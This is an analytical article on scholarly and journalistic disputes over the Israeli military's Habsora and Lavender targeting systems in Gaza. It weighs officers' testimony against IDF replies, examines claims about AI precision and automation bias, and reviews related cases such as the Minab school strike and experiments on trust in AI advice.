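# Scholarly critiques of algorithmic targeting in Gaza

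## What are Habsora and Lavender, and what is disputed about them?

Habsora (Hebrew for "the Gospel") and Lavender are two data systems that the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) has used in the war in Gaza that began after Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023. Habsora suggests buildings and other physical objects to intelligence analysts as possible military targets. Journalists' sources describe Lavender as a tool that scores Gaza residents on how likely they are to belong to armed groups, while the IDF calls it a database. Software that ranks or recommends options while a person formally decides is called a decision-support system.

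Both systems became widely known through press reports in November 2023 and April 2024, and scholars have argued over them since. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology, read the reports as evidence against the claim that AI makes targeting more precise. Neil Renic and Elke Schwarz, who write on the ethics of war, argue that such systems exist to produce more targets rather than better ones. Ori Schwarz, a sociologist, has used interviews with officers to ask whether the technology caused the destruction or served to justify it. These scholars rely on mostly anonymous testimony and on what the IDF has chosen to publish.

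### From surveillance to strike

"Kill chain" is the military term for the steps from finding a possible target to striking it and assessing the result. The IDF (2024) described its own version in *The IDF's Use of Data Technologies in Intelligence Processing*, which it published in June 2024 and last updated on 19 October 2026. An analyst uses satellite and aerial imagery, intercepted communications, informants' reports, sensor readings, captured documents and open sources to propose an object or a person as a target, and an authorised intelligence officer must approve the proposal. The decision then passes from the intelligence staff to an operational commander, who decides whether, when and how to attack, with advice from planners, lawyers and other specialists.

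The target bank is the stock of approved targets that have not yet been attacked, and it can run low. About 48 hours into the war, Herzi Halevi, then chief of staff, told ministers that 1,500 targets had been hit from the air, according to a newspaper account that Ben Daniel (2026) repeats in *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*. When asked why not 5,000, Halevi answered that the army did not have that many approved targets.

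Under the laws of war, the principle of distinction permits attacks only on combatants and military objectives. It applies first when an analyst decides what counts as a target. The principle of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. It applies later, when officers estimate how many civilians a strike is likely to kill.

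Habsora and Lavender are both used early in the targeting process, after data is collected and before an analyst proposes a target. Habsora combines separate datasets and directs the analyst to objects that are more likely to have a military link. For example, if satellite images, phone data and informants' reports about a militant repeatedly pointed to the same address, Habsora would flag that address, which in Gaza would often be the family's home. (The example comes from Christopher Elliott, a war crimes researcher whose attempt to reconcile the rival accounts is discussed below.) Lavender cross-references data in a similar way to identify people rather than objects.

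Another tool, "Where's Daddy?", comes near the end of the targeting chain. According to The Conversation's summary of the reporting, it monitored people whom Lavender had identified and alerted the military when they returned home.

A person must approve each target that the systems propose, which specialists call having a human in the loop. Both sides accept this but disagree about how much work that person did.

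### Abraham's two investigations

Much of the public evidence comes from one reporter, Yuval Abraham, who wrote both investigations for the Israeli sites +972 Magazine and Local Call. For the first, *'A Mass Assassination Factory'*, Abraham (2023) drew on seven current and former intelligence officials who spoke anonymously. Common Dreams noted that he also used official statements, interviews with Palestinians and documentation from Gaza. Abraham linked the scale of the bombing to Habsora, wider permission to hit non-military targets, and looser limits on expected civilian deaths. The title phrase came from a former intelligence officer.

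Aviv Kochavi, a former IDF chief of staff, said that Habsora produced 100 targets a day during the fighting of May 2021, whereas analysts working by hand had produced about 50 a year. On 10 November 2023, the 35th day of the new war, the IDF said it had attacked 15,000 targets, or roughly 430 a day. That total was more than twice the number attacked in the 51-day war of 2014. Kochavi's figures can't be compared directly with the IDF's because his count proposed targets rather than strikes, and the IDF has not said how many of the 15,000 targets Habsora had proposed.

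For the second investigation, *'Lavender'*, Abraham (2024) spoke to six intelligence officers, all of whom had served in the current war and had used AI first-hand to generate targets for assassination. Four of their figures recur throughout the later debate:

- Lavender marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, low-ranking ones included. This counts people marked and not people attacked.
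- Officers checked a sample of its output and found it about 90 percent accurate. They knew, in other words, that about one mark in ten was what they regarded as an error, sometimes a person with only a loose connection to an armed group or none.
- One officer gave each name about 20 seconds before authorising a bombing, enough to make sure that the person was male.
- In the first weeks, Abraham reported, the army allowed the deaths of 15 to 20 civilians for each junior operative it attacked.

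The officers added that the army preferred to strike these people at home, usually at night and with their families present, because they were easiest to find there.

The testimony does not support applying the error rate and review time to all 37,000 people, because the 10 percent rate comes from one sample and the 20 seconds per name from one officer. Doing so would give 3,700 people wrongly marked and about 206 hours for a single officer to clear the list. The officers also did not say that being marked led automatically to a strike. Gabriel Colodro pointed out, in The Jerusalem Post's *Israel's AI in Gaza, unpacking the claims of NAZA documentary*, that Abraham's own report repeatedly describes a collateral-damage calculation as the condition for a strike. The officers alleged that the army had given sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists, with no duty to examine the underlying intelligence,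 and that they came to treat its output as though a person had decided. Psychologists would look here for automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it.

### The IDF's reply

Fortune (2024) reported that +972 had shared its material with The Guardian. In a written response to that newspaper, the IDF denied using any AI system that identifies militants or tries to predict whether a person is one. It described Lavender as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence on members of armed groups, not a list of people the army had cleared for attack. It said that analysts had to examine every target independently, and that officers assessed expected civilian harm for each strike and never by category. The IDF also rejected outright the claim that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

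According to the June 2024 statement, the intelligence directorate's standing procedure bars analysts from basing a target solely on a Habsora suggestion and requires them to look into the sources behind it. Appearing in Lavender is likewise not enough to identify a person as someone the army may attack. The IDF maintains that the tools only give analysts faster access to information they could otherwise reach, and that analysts make fewer errors as a result.

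Two Israeli academics outside the army, Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan, support this account. They say the tools are used at a very preliminary stage, and that legal advisers and more senior intelligence officers then review the recommendations in a "target room". Mimran adds that these reviewers sometimes reject a proposal and send it back.

Most of the IDF's statement describes what its procedures require and forbid. An officer who spent 20 seconds on a name in October 2023 would have been breaking those procedures or working under an exception to them, and the statement addresses neither possibility. The IDF also denies that its systems select targets autonomously, which does not quite answer the allegation, because the officers who spoke to Abraham said that people approved the targets but barely looked at them. The headline of the second investigation, which described the machine as "directing"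 a bombing spree, somewhat encouraged the reading that the machine chose targets itself.

### Elliott's reconciliation and Cox's objections

In April 2024, Elliott proposed in *Expedient or Reckless* that the IDF and the officers were both telling the truth, but about different things. On this reading, the IDF described what the tools are designed to do and how the targeting process should run, while the officers described the first weeks of an unexpected war, when tools meant to aid analysis came to be used to validate targets.

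On this reading, Lavender works like a search with preset criteria. Someone defines the attributes of a Hamas member, and the software finds the people who match and shows them to the analyst on a map or diagram. If the criteria are loose (a man of fighting age with some connection to someone in Hamas's political, military or administrative apparatus), a match is little evidence that the army may lawfully attack the person. According to the newspapers' sources, Unit 8200, the army's signals intelligence unit, set the criteria and widened them in the first weeks. A list of 37,000 names could then be a reasonable starting point, provided that enough analysts went on to examine it.

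Elliott thought it implausible that lawyers could review targets carefully at the pace of the strikes. The Israeli air force had announced that it struck 800 targets in the first 20 hours of its campaign and 3,600 in the first 100 hours, an average of 36 an hour over the longer period. Mimran had estimated that at most 50 lawyers worked on rotation, and Elliott guessed from this that about ten were reviewing targets at any one moment.

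The arithmetic is weaker than it looks because it uses the rate at which aircraft struck targets, not the rate at which staff examined them. Some targets must have been in the target bank since before the war, as Elliott concedes. Ten lawyers sharing 36 targets an hour would also have nearly 17 minutes for each, which is hurried but far longer than 20 seconds. The number of lawyers is also disputed. Zlochin (2026), in *NAZA documentary twists IDF safeguards for civilians into a blood libel*, puts it at around 100 within hours of the Hamas attack.

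Elliott also worried about another tool, Fire Factory, which Mimran and Dahan describe as combining the development of a target with the choice of means to attack it. Elliott thought that intelligence and operations staff should keep these tasks separate, so that the people who carry out strikes do not also decide whom to strike.

Brian Cox, a former US judge advocate (a military lawyer) who had taken part in thousands of target reviews, replied at length beneath the essay. Cox argued that Elliott misunderstood formal collateral damage estimation, which is a specific procedure for deliberate, planned attacks. An army that skips it in an urgent case does not break the law by doing so, Cox wrote, though it must still weigh the harm to civilians. Cox added that a lawyer need not see every file, because commanders are trained in the law and apply it themselves. Cox also denied that there is or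 should be a wall between intelligence and operations, since the two staffs work side by side and separating them would put civilians at greater risk.

Elliott conceded that some urgent strikes allow only a shortened estimate, but argued that few of the first 3,600 targets could have been urgent. No Israeli troops were yet in Gaza and the main threat came from rocket launchers, so the army had time for the full procedure. Israel also cites legal review as proof that its air campaign is lawful, so critics may fairly ask how much review there was. On the division of staff roles, Elliott cited an official Australian inquiry into special forces in Afghanistan that found operations staff pushing into intelligence work and getting around restraints on targeting.

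Cox's remaining objection, the most important for later scholarship, was that Elliott relied on press reports, whose sources' credibility no reader can assess. Cox called this hearsay and thought it could not support the claim that an army had used technology to speed up "collective revenge" on civilians. Cox found it equally reasonable to think that the IDF takes the law seriously and uses software to improve its targeting. Elliott, a former journalist, trusted the outlets' methods and noted that the officers' account matched the IDF's on many points. The two accounts do agree on what the tools do and how fast the strikes came, but that agreement does not extend to the 20-second reviews or the civilian allowances. Elliott also remarks on the IDF's silence about the 20 seconds, but that silence does not confirm the officers' account.

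### The testimony of 2026

More witnesses have since spoken to the same reporter. In *'NAZA'*, Abraham and Szor (2026) introduced their documentary of the same name, which The Guardian produced. The title comes from the Hebrew acronym for collateral damage. They interviewed 24 Israeli soldiers, most of them intelligence officers, and concealed their identities. Some of this testimony had already appeared in their earlier reports, so adding the 24 to the earlier seven and six could count some people twice.

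In September, an IDF spokesperson said that no one could verify who the witnesses were or whether they had served. On 1 October, the IDF issued a seven-point response, which Ben Kimon (2026) reported in *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at 'NAZA' film*. The IDF said it had never planned a strike in which it expected to kill anything close to 500 civilians. It also said its binding directives had never automatically authorised a fixed number of civilian deaths, such as 20 for a junior operative or 200 for a senior commander. The IDF thereby denied having a standing rule, but not that commanders had approved such numbers case by case.

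According to i24NEWS's *'The tragic consequences of war do not justify distorting the facts'* (2026), the army also complained that the film gives no targets, dates or places for the strikes it describes, and that its witnesses knew only the early, intelligence stage of the process. The army did not have a copy of the film and relied on a representative's account of a public screening and on other published material. The Guardian responds that some witnesses took part in final approval, and that it checked their accounts against leaked classified documents and investigations of individual strikes. If so, the army is wrong about what those witnesses knew, but readers cannot check this because neither the documents nor the witnesses' names are public.

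### The dead

Ben Daniel cites Gaza Health Ministry figures of more than 72,000 people killed and 171,000 wounded by February 2026. Israeli officials disputed the ministry's counts for most of the war, but in January 2026 military officials reportedly accepted a total of around 70,000 deaths. UN analysts used satellite images to identify some 193,000 buildings damaged or destroyed by July 2025, about 78 percent of the territory's structures.

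The total death toll is now largely agreed, and the dispute has shifted to how many of the dead were fighters and how many were civilians. The ministry's count does not separate the two, and the IDF rejects the ratios in the film. The totals also cover the whole war, including deaths in strikes that involved neither system.

### Agreed, disputed and unknown

- Agreed: both tools help analysts find targets, a person formally approves every strike, and the IDF estimates civilian deaths in advance.
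- Disputed: whether Lavender predicts who is a militant or only organises what analysts already know, how seriously officers reviewed its output in the first weeks, and whether they worked to set allowances of civilian deaths.
- Unknown: the criteria that put a person on Lavender's list, and the number of strikes that began with a suggestion from either system. As of 7 December 2026, according to i24NEWS's *IDF disputes allegations in documentary NAZA* (2026), the IDF had also not released the split between civilians and combatants in the strikes at issue, or said how often officers overrode the tools.

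## Does AI make targeting more precise?

Lucy Suchman argues that secrecy about Lavender's criteria undermines the claim that AI makes targeting more precise, because the claim depends on those criteria. Suchman is professor emerita at Lancaster University and works in science and technology studies, which examines how technology and society shape each other. She developed most of her argument before the war in *Algorithmic Warfare and the Reinvention of Accuracy*, which is about the US military, and applied it to Gaza in *The Criminal Imprecision of Algorithmic Warfare* (2025).

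### Two meanings of precision

Precision can mean that a weapon hits what its operators aimed at, or that they were right to regard it as a target. Suchman criticizes armed forces for claiming the second kind of precision when they have demonstrated only the first. If analysts have picked the wrong house, a better-guided missile is more likely to hit it and kill the family inside.

Suchman credits the point to Grégoire Chamayou's book *A Theory of the Drone*. She also draws on critics of the Strategic Defense Initiative, the missile shield that the US planned in the 1980s. These critics distinguished between checking that a system meets its specification and checking that the specification fits the world where the system will be used. Engineers can do much of the first check on a test range, but the second requires knowledge of the place and its people.

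Suchman's evidence from before Gaza includes the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's count of 3,341 deaths in US drone strikes in Pakistan between 2004 and 2015. Only 52 of the dead, or 1.6 percent, were known high-value targets. Another 724 were identifiable as civilians or children, and 2,565, about 77 percent, were classed as "other". Suchman contrasts these figures with a 2012 suggestion by John Brennan, President Obama's counterterrorism adviser, that no earlier weapon had let its users distinguish more effectively between a terrorist and a civilian. The count doesn't prove Brennan wrong, since many of the "other" dead may have been ordinary fighters, but a public record that leaves about three-quarters of the dead unidentified can't support his claim either.

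### Ground truth and the pickup truck

Developers train a machine-learning system on labelled examples, which they call ground truth, and then measure how often its output agrees with such labels. People made the labels, though the term suggests plain fact. Drawing on the sociologist Florian Jaton, Suchman points out that a system applies its ground truth to every new case it processes. If the labels are wrong, the system can get a perfect score and still give wrong answers.

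Suchman's main example is Project Maven, which the US Department of Defense announced in April 2017 to sort drone video that it was collecting faster than it could use. Workers labelled 150,000 images by hand under 38 categories, including "ISIS pickup truck". A picture of a truck seldom shows whose it is. UT Austin iSchool's *Guest Lecturer Dr. Lucy Suchman Warns of Risks of AI* (2026) quotes her as saying in a 2026 lecture that the designation "is not something that the object itself carries with it".

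Whoever applied the label must have relied on something more, perhaps a flag, a mounted gun, the location or an intelligence report. Software trained on those images learns whatever visible features the labelled trucks shared. It then applies the label to other trucks with those features, which could include a farmer's, without the labeller's background knowledge.

How much this matters depends on the features. A heavy machine gun bolted to the truck bed is good evidence, while a common make of truck on a road that militants use is very poor evidence. The Pentagon disclosed how many categories there were but few details about them, and it withheld all 5,000 documents about Google's work on the project from freedom of information requests. The example therefore shows how a category can contain a hidden judgment, but not how often Maven mislabelled a truck.

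The same reasoning applies to Lavender, if Abraham's sources described it correctly. Analysts decided who counted as a known member of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The system then searched the surveillance data, which in Gaza includes phone signals, checkpoint records and intercepted messages, for features that went with membership. It scored everyone in the dataset from 1 to 100 on those features, and someone had to choose the score above which a person became a suspect. A high score means that a person resembles people whom Israeli intelligence already regarded as militants. A militant's brother who shares his address and many of his phone contacts might also score high.

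Lavender's reported accuracy of 90 percent measures how often the officers who checked a sample agreed with the system. The officers may have had better evidence than the system did, but if they relied on the same assumptions about who counts as a militant, their check would not have revealed errors in those assumptions.

### Guesses from correlation

The IDF denies that Lavender predicts anything and calls it a database. In *»Eine sorgfältig konstruierte Maschine der Gewalt«* ("A Carefully Constructed Machine of Violence"), Jutta Weber (2024), a technology researcher at Paderborn University, points out that even for a database, someone had to define who counts as a Hamas operative. Like Elliott's loose search criteria, a vague definition can include innocent people without any machine learning. Weber adds that analysts have a motive to apply the definition broadly because they fear missing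 someone.

Weber writes more broadly about the reasoning behind such systems. Data mining is a search for correlations, based on the assumption that things that occurred together in the past will do so again. In link analysis, for instance, a person who often contacts a suspect becomes more suspicious, even if the two are relatives or friends. Searches conducted for the "disposition matrix", the Obama administration's central list of people to kill or capture, often extended two or three contacts out from a suspect. Weber calls this abductive reasoning, or generating possible explanations for a pattern. Detectives also reason this way, but they are supposed to test their guesses before acting on them.

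Weber concludes that error is built into these systems and won't disappear as they mature. Simple arithmetic supports part of this claim, since a test that wrongly marked only 1 percent of Gaza's roughly two million people would mark 20,000. Eric Schmidt, then chair of Google's parent company and an admirer of Project Maven, acknowledged in 2017 that terrorism is so rare that there are few examples to train a system on.

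Her evidence about Lavender is thin. She infers much of how it works from American programmes, and her suggestion that it draws on social media is a guess. She also reports that, of the tens of thousands of people who complained about being on the US terrorist watchlist, 98 percent were false positives. But those people were mistaken for others with similar names, which has little to do with correlation, and people who complain are not a fair sample of the list. Every way of sorting people produces errors, even review by a panel of careful analysts, so it isn't enough to say that error is built in.

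Suchman turns from the labels to the data behind them in her part of *Re-Engaging Technoscience in and beyond Science and Technology Studies*, a three-part article by Allen, Prainsack and Suchman (2025). She examines a Pentagon diagram of a planned command network in which "data" enters from the left margin as if it came ready-made. By then, people have already chosen the sensors and decided which signals matter. The data can include a phone's location but usually leaves out why its owner visited a house.

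Suchman thinks it misleading to treat the problem as "bias", a defect that better data could remove, because all data leave something out. She adds that she is describing the limits of data and the conditions for using it responsibly, not condemning all use of it. This is a more moderate position than in her earlier article, where she wrote that automated analysis "can only serve to exacerbate" discriminatory and indiscriminate targeting. If data can be used responsibly, then whether a particular tool makes targeting worse has to be determined case by case.

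### Damage and accuracy

In an early 2024 essay for the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, Suchman also wrote that the bombing of Gaza had shifted the case for AI targeting from accuracy to the rate of destruction. She based this on Abraham's account that Habsora was used to keep up the supply of targets, and on a remark by the IDF spokesman Daniel Hagari that in the bombing "the emphasis is on damage and not on accuracy".

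Suchman relies heavily on this remark and calls it an admission in both of her 2025 pieces. She quotes it in English from Abraham's 2023 report, without the Hebrew or the surrounding sentences. The quoted words are about bombing and don't mention software. "Accuracy" here could easily mean where the bombs land, which is the first of the two meanings that Suchman wants to keep separate. A spokesman could put damage first in one phase of a bombing campaign and still believe that Habsora identifies targets better than analysts do. The IDF has not given up that belief, since it still credited its tools with reducing error in its June 2024 statement.

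Habsora's output is better evidence of a change in purpose than Hagari's remark. Kochavi argued from volume when he cited the system's daily total. But he was describing the fighting of May 2021, and the appeal of speed is older still. According to the memorandum that set it up in 2017, Project Maven would provide intelligence "at speed", and Suchman herself quotes General William Westmoreland, then US Army chief of staff, predicting in 1969 a battlefield where the army could locate and destroy targets almost instantly. Armies seem to have wanted both speed and accuracy all along. Gaza may have changed which of the two people talked about, but Hagari's remark is too slight to show that the technology's purpose changed.

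### The hypothesis that AI reduces misidentification

Like Suchman, Robert Work, who announced Project Maven as deputy defence secretary, sees the problem as one of identifying targets correctly. In a February 2021 remark that Suchman quotes, he said that misidentification is the biggest cause of accidental attacks. Humans make such mistakes all the time in battle, he said, and the hypothesis, still "to be proven", is that AI will make fewer and so reduce deaths among civilians and friendly troops. He called it a moral imperative at least to pursue the idea. His hypothesis is about the second meaning of precision, correct identification, so he can't fairly be accused of confusing the two.

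There are good reasons to think AI could make targeting more precise. Analysts get tired, and they may never see a report that contradicts their own. Software can search every record at once and flag conflicts. It can also apply the same test to every case, and when developers find an error, they can correct it for all later cases. The IDF makes a narrower claim of this kind about its own tools. If a tool did reduce misidentification, an army that refused to use it would be responsible for deaths it could have prevented.

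Suchman calls the hypothesis magical thinking, because automated systems have the same limits as the human knowledge they learn from. This is partly right. Suppose a hundred people label images and their mistakes are unrelated. A system trained on all their labels can do better than any one of them, since the mistakes tend to cancel out. But if all hundred assume that a man who often phones a militant must be one, the system will learn that assumption. So Work could be right about errors that come from fatigue or overlooking something, while Suchman is right about errors that come from shared assumptions.

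Public tests are scarce. According to Pentagon data that Air Force Times cited in 2026, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. The figures date from 2024 or earlier, so they are weak evidence about current systems. They also measure only object recognition, and a system could recognise every truck correctly and still misjudge which ones belonged to ISIS. In *AI Aids the Pretense of Military “Precision”*, a short essay for the journal *Issues in Science and Technology*, Suchman notes that neither the Pentagon nor allied militaries publish the information outsiders need to judge the validity of their systems. This secrecy weakens the case that the tools are precise, but it also keeps her from showing that they do worse than people.

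### What automation adds

Analysts working without AI also classify people by proxy, as Suchman's own examples show. In 2010, US forces in the Afghan district of Uruzgan killed 23 unarmed people whom they had misread as a threat. The journalist Azmat Khan and her team reviewed more than 1,300 Pentagon assessments of reported civilian deaths from strikes between 2014 and 2018, and found repeated failures to detect civilians or to investigate on the ground. These cases are good evidence against the claim that American targeting was precise, but they can't show that automation makes targeting less precise, because people identified the targets.

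Most obviously, automation applies a rule to more people. An analyst who treats phone contacts as a sign of membership can apply that rule only to the people whose files come up. Lavender, if the officers are right, applied such rules to most of Gaza's population, so a weak proxy could mark thousands of people instead of a handful. Errors also become more uniform, because a bad rule in shared software affects everyone who uses it rather than one analyst's work, although it is also easier to correct once someone notices. And an officer who sees a score of 85 out of 100 can't tell which phone calls produced it, or who decided that those calls mattered.

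A plain database can do most of this too. If the army shares one list of militants and an entry is wrong, every analyst who consults it gets the same wrong answer.

### The school in Minab

Suchman applied the argument to the new US-Israeli war with Iran in a guest lecture to doctoral students at the University of Texas at Austin on 10 March 2026. Alongside the "ISIS pickup truck", Suchman discussed a missile strike on a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, on 28 February, the first day of the war. Airwars (2026), which monitors civilian harm, estimates that the strike killed at least 157 people, the vast majority of them children. AI's role in the strike had not been established at the time of the lecture. The next day, The New York Times (2026) reported that investigators had been examining whether AI models or other data tools were to blame.

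Much more has come out since, mostly from anonymous officials. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation whose sources took part in the Pentagon's internal review. They said that military records still labelled the school as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, and that the Maven Smart System, which grew out of Project Maven, included it among the sites it recommended attacking. They also said that some staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much. Bloomberg did not report that the software ordered the attack, and the Pentagon had not published its findings as of 23 October.

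The record was out of date. The site had once been part of a military compound, but satellite images had shown walls, separate entrances and a playground for years, according to Chennamkulath (2026) in *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that an analyst flagged the changes in 2019, but the note never reached the people choosing targets. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* cites CNN's sources as saying that the targeting platform contained alerts to re-verify old intelligence and that staff ignored them to save time.

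On this account, the missiles were precise in the first sense but the targeting was wrong in the second, as Suchman's distinction allows. The account gives less support to her view that technology can't help. The label that led to the strike was a database entry that people had failed to update, and Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* had already reported in March that human error was the cause. Software that compared old satellite images with new ones might have caught the error.

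US Central Command has since expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). Suchman had complained a year earlier that human failures are regularly used to justify more automation. In this case the new checks address a real weakness. But an analyst had already spotted the changes at Minab and the platform already had alerts, so better checks will help only if someone acts on what they find.

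## Do speed and scale erode the judgment of the people who approve strikes?

Suchman asks whether targeting systems pick out the right people, while Renic and Elke Schwarz (2023), in *Crimes of Dispassion*, are more concerned with the people who use such systems. They argue that systematic killing wears down the restraint of those who take part, even when nobody involved is angry or cruel. Their article, published online on 1 December 2023, is about lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. It does not discuss Gaza, but later that month Renic and Schwarz applied its argument to Habsora in a short essay, *Inhuman-in-the-loop*.

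Supporters of autonomous weapons often point out that machines don't panic or seek revenge. Renic and Elke Schwarz accept that rage and fear cause atrocities, but argue that officials carried out some of the worst killing in modern history calmly and systematically, after sorting people into categories. Their examples include British operations in the Boer War, the Nazi camps and the American "body count" in Vietnam, where commanders measured success by enemy dead and troops treated almost anyone in loose black clothing as a potential enemy. They deny any moral equivalence between genocide and autonomous weapons. Vietnam is the most useful comparison for Gaza, because an officer quoted by Abraham also described constant pressure from above for numbers ("bring us more targets").

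### Kelman's three processes

In 1973 the psychologist Herbert Kelman asked how ordinary people come to take part in mass violence. He thought hostility towards the victims only partly explained it, and he identified three conditions that weaken the usual inhibitions against killing: authorization, routinization and dehumanization.

Authorization occurs when a superior orders, encourages or quietly permits violence, and subordinates stop treating the decision as theirs. Renic and Elke Schwarz extend the idea to machines, arguing that an operator who can't follow how a system reached its result, and has only seconds to respond, defers to it because it seems neutral and more capable. They equate this with automation bias. In their Gaza essay, they add that operators probably don't know what data the system learned from or how anyone measured its success, and that people short of time tend to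 prefer action to inaction. They write that this "has likely proven true" in Gaza but quote no officer who reviewed targets.

Abraham's second investigation, published four months later, has better evidence, though it fits Kelman's original idea more closely than their extension of it. The Zurich philosopher Atay Kozlovski (2024), in *When Algorithms Decide Who is a Target*, highlights testimony that officers were in effect asked to treat Lavender's classification of a person as an order. Another source described a protocol under which an officer who wasn't sure the machine was right should go ahead because "statistically it's fine". These officers knew that Lavender made mistakes, but they were obeying a policy and didn't need to trust the machine to do so.

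Routinization breaks killing into repeated steps, so people have fewer decisions to make and concentrate on doing their own step properly. A queue of targets fits this description well, since each case arrives in much the same form and the reviewer's job is to clear the queue. For Gaza, the essay cites the speed at which Habsora produces targets, which shows how long the queue might be but not how reviewers handled it. The later testimony is again more direct. The officer who spent 20 seconds on each name told Abraham that he had "zero added value as a human".

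Elke Schwarz's best example of hurried approval comes from the US military. In The Conversation in April 2024, she cited a Bloomberg report that an operator could sign off on 80 targets an hour with the Maven system, compared with 30 without it. That is 45 seconds per target instead of two minutes. An army officer described the work as "Accept. Accept. Accept." But two minutes is also short, so approvals were already hurried before the software.

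Dehumanization strips victims of the status that would normally protect them. Renic and Elke Schwarz think it also damages the perpetrators, who stop acting on their own values. They argue that AI strengthens dehumanization by reducing a person to data points and a probability, which the person cannot contest. An American intelligence source said that staff stopped using the names of people hunted by drones, who became "just a 'selector' to an analyst" (an identifier such as a phone number).

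The Gaza essay repeats Kelman's definition but has no comparable evidence of how Israeli officers thought or spoke about the people they reviewed. Kozlovski cites an example from Abraham's report, in which software estimated the civilians left in a house by reducing the number of pre-war residents by the share of the neighbourhood that had supposedly fled. This sometimes produced fractions of a person, and Kozlovski objects that there is no such thing as half a person. But any average can be a fraction, and an estimate of 2.5 civilians might restrain an officer more than no estimate. The source who said that "mistakes were treated statistically" offers better evidence of indifference.

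In *Devalued Humanity*, published in March 2024, Elke Schwarz took the argument further. She drew on Günther Anders, a philosopher who believed people can now build things whose effects they can't imagine and so can't feel responsible for. She wrote that AI systems can only "see" humans as objects and therefore dehumanise anyone they identify as a target. Yet David Livingstone Smith, whom she cites on dehumanisation, defines it as an attitude, a way of thinking about other people. Software has no attitudes, and a paper file also reduces a person to a few facts. Her claim needs evidence that officers who work with these systems come to place less value on the people the systems identify. The evidence from drones is mixed. *Crimes of Dispassion* acknowledges in a footnote that many accounts of drone use stress intimacy and psychological strain.

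The essay's boldest claim is that "target expansion, not refinement" is the purpose and the result of systems like Habsora. Its evidence is the rate of target production and a death toll that had passed 18,000. Those deaths might show that restraint had failed, but not that Kelman's processes caused the failure. The essay also says there is extensive evidence of hostility in Israel's response to 7 October. Hostility could explain much of the killing even if software played no part.

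### Twenty seconds or twenty minutes

The researchers Gould, Hoijtink and Arentze, also writing in The Conversation in April 2024, argued that judgment can weaken because any accuracy rate that sounds reasonably high lets people delegate their trust to the system. Reviewers who had heard the 90 percent accuracy figure for Lavender might feel little need to check whether the next name was right.

The three researchers also warned that fleeing the bombing could make civilians look like militants. The reported signs of Hamas membership included changing phones every few months and moving house often, and displaced civilians move repeatedly and give their phones to relatives. If Lavender did use those signs, the war could have raised their scores. In that case, the 90 percent figure might have gone out of date, because it came from a check in the first weeks, though the researchers do not say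 this.

Reviewing the 37,000 names on Lavender's list at 20 seconds each would take about 206 hours, or one long day for 20 officers. At 20 minutes each, a figure used here as an illustration and not an official standard, it would take about 12,300 hours, or two months for the same 20 officers working ten hours a day. A hundred officers could do it in under two weeks.

The army needed to review only the people it meant to attack, not everyone on the list. In the first 35 days it struck roughly 430 targets of all kinds per day. Spending 20 minutes on each would take about 143 hours a day, the work of 15 officers, plus any time spent on proposals they rejected. Trained analysts may have been scarce, but this workload was not impossible for an army of Israel's size. If reviews really lasted 20 seconds, someone had decided that was enough, because the length of the list did not make such short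 reviews unavoidable.

*The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, says the reported haste probably came from a mix of automation bias, pressure to approve many targets and fatigue. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) doubt that the reviews were as short as reported. In a footnote, they call the early reports "likely incorrect" and say that the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels that commanders accepted. They cite one newspaper investigation for this. Both accounts could be true, since a commander who accepts lower confidence has less reason to demand a long review.

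### Experiments on automation bias

People have died both because operators trusted automated systems too much and because they trusted them too little. In 2003, two accidents involving the Patriot missile system killed three people. Failures in the system's automated tracking and identification contributed, as did an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings. In 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification.

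The largest experiment, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), tested 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones and then classified ten partly or fully obscured examples, with seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds they then received advice attributed to either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random. People with the least background in AI switched after AI advice about 20 percent of the time. The rate peaked at 25 percent among people who knew a little more and fell to 16 percent among those who knew most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. But the switching rates measure how much people relied on AI, and some of the advice they took was correct.

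Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier study. They looked at the easier rounds, in which a careful participant could check the answer against a guide. The public followed wrong AI advice in 9.0 percent of trials and the cadets in 3.9 percent. Counting only the trials in which the AI was wrong, the adjusted estimates were 18.2 percent for the public and 8.3 percent for the cadets. Both groups rejected correct advice much more often, in about 45 percent of trials. Some participants may have been confident in their first answer rather than suspicious of the AI.

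Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) got a very different result in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. Their participants, 135 in a laboratory and 423 online, watched a rapid series of images marked as containing enemies or civilians. They then had to recall how one of the images had been marked and decide whether to fire a missile. The researchers reminded them that errors could kill children. A robot that described itself as fallible agreed or disagreed with each answer at random. When it disagreed, participants reversed their identification 58.3 percent of the time in the first experiment and 67.3 percent in the second. In those cases accuracy fell from 72.1 to 53.8 percent in the first experiment and from 65.0 to 41.3 percent in the second, where guessing would have given about 50 percent.

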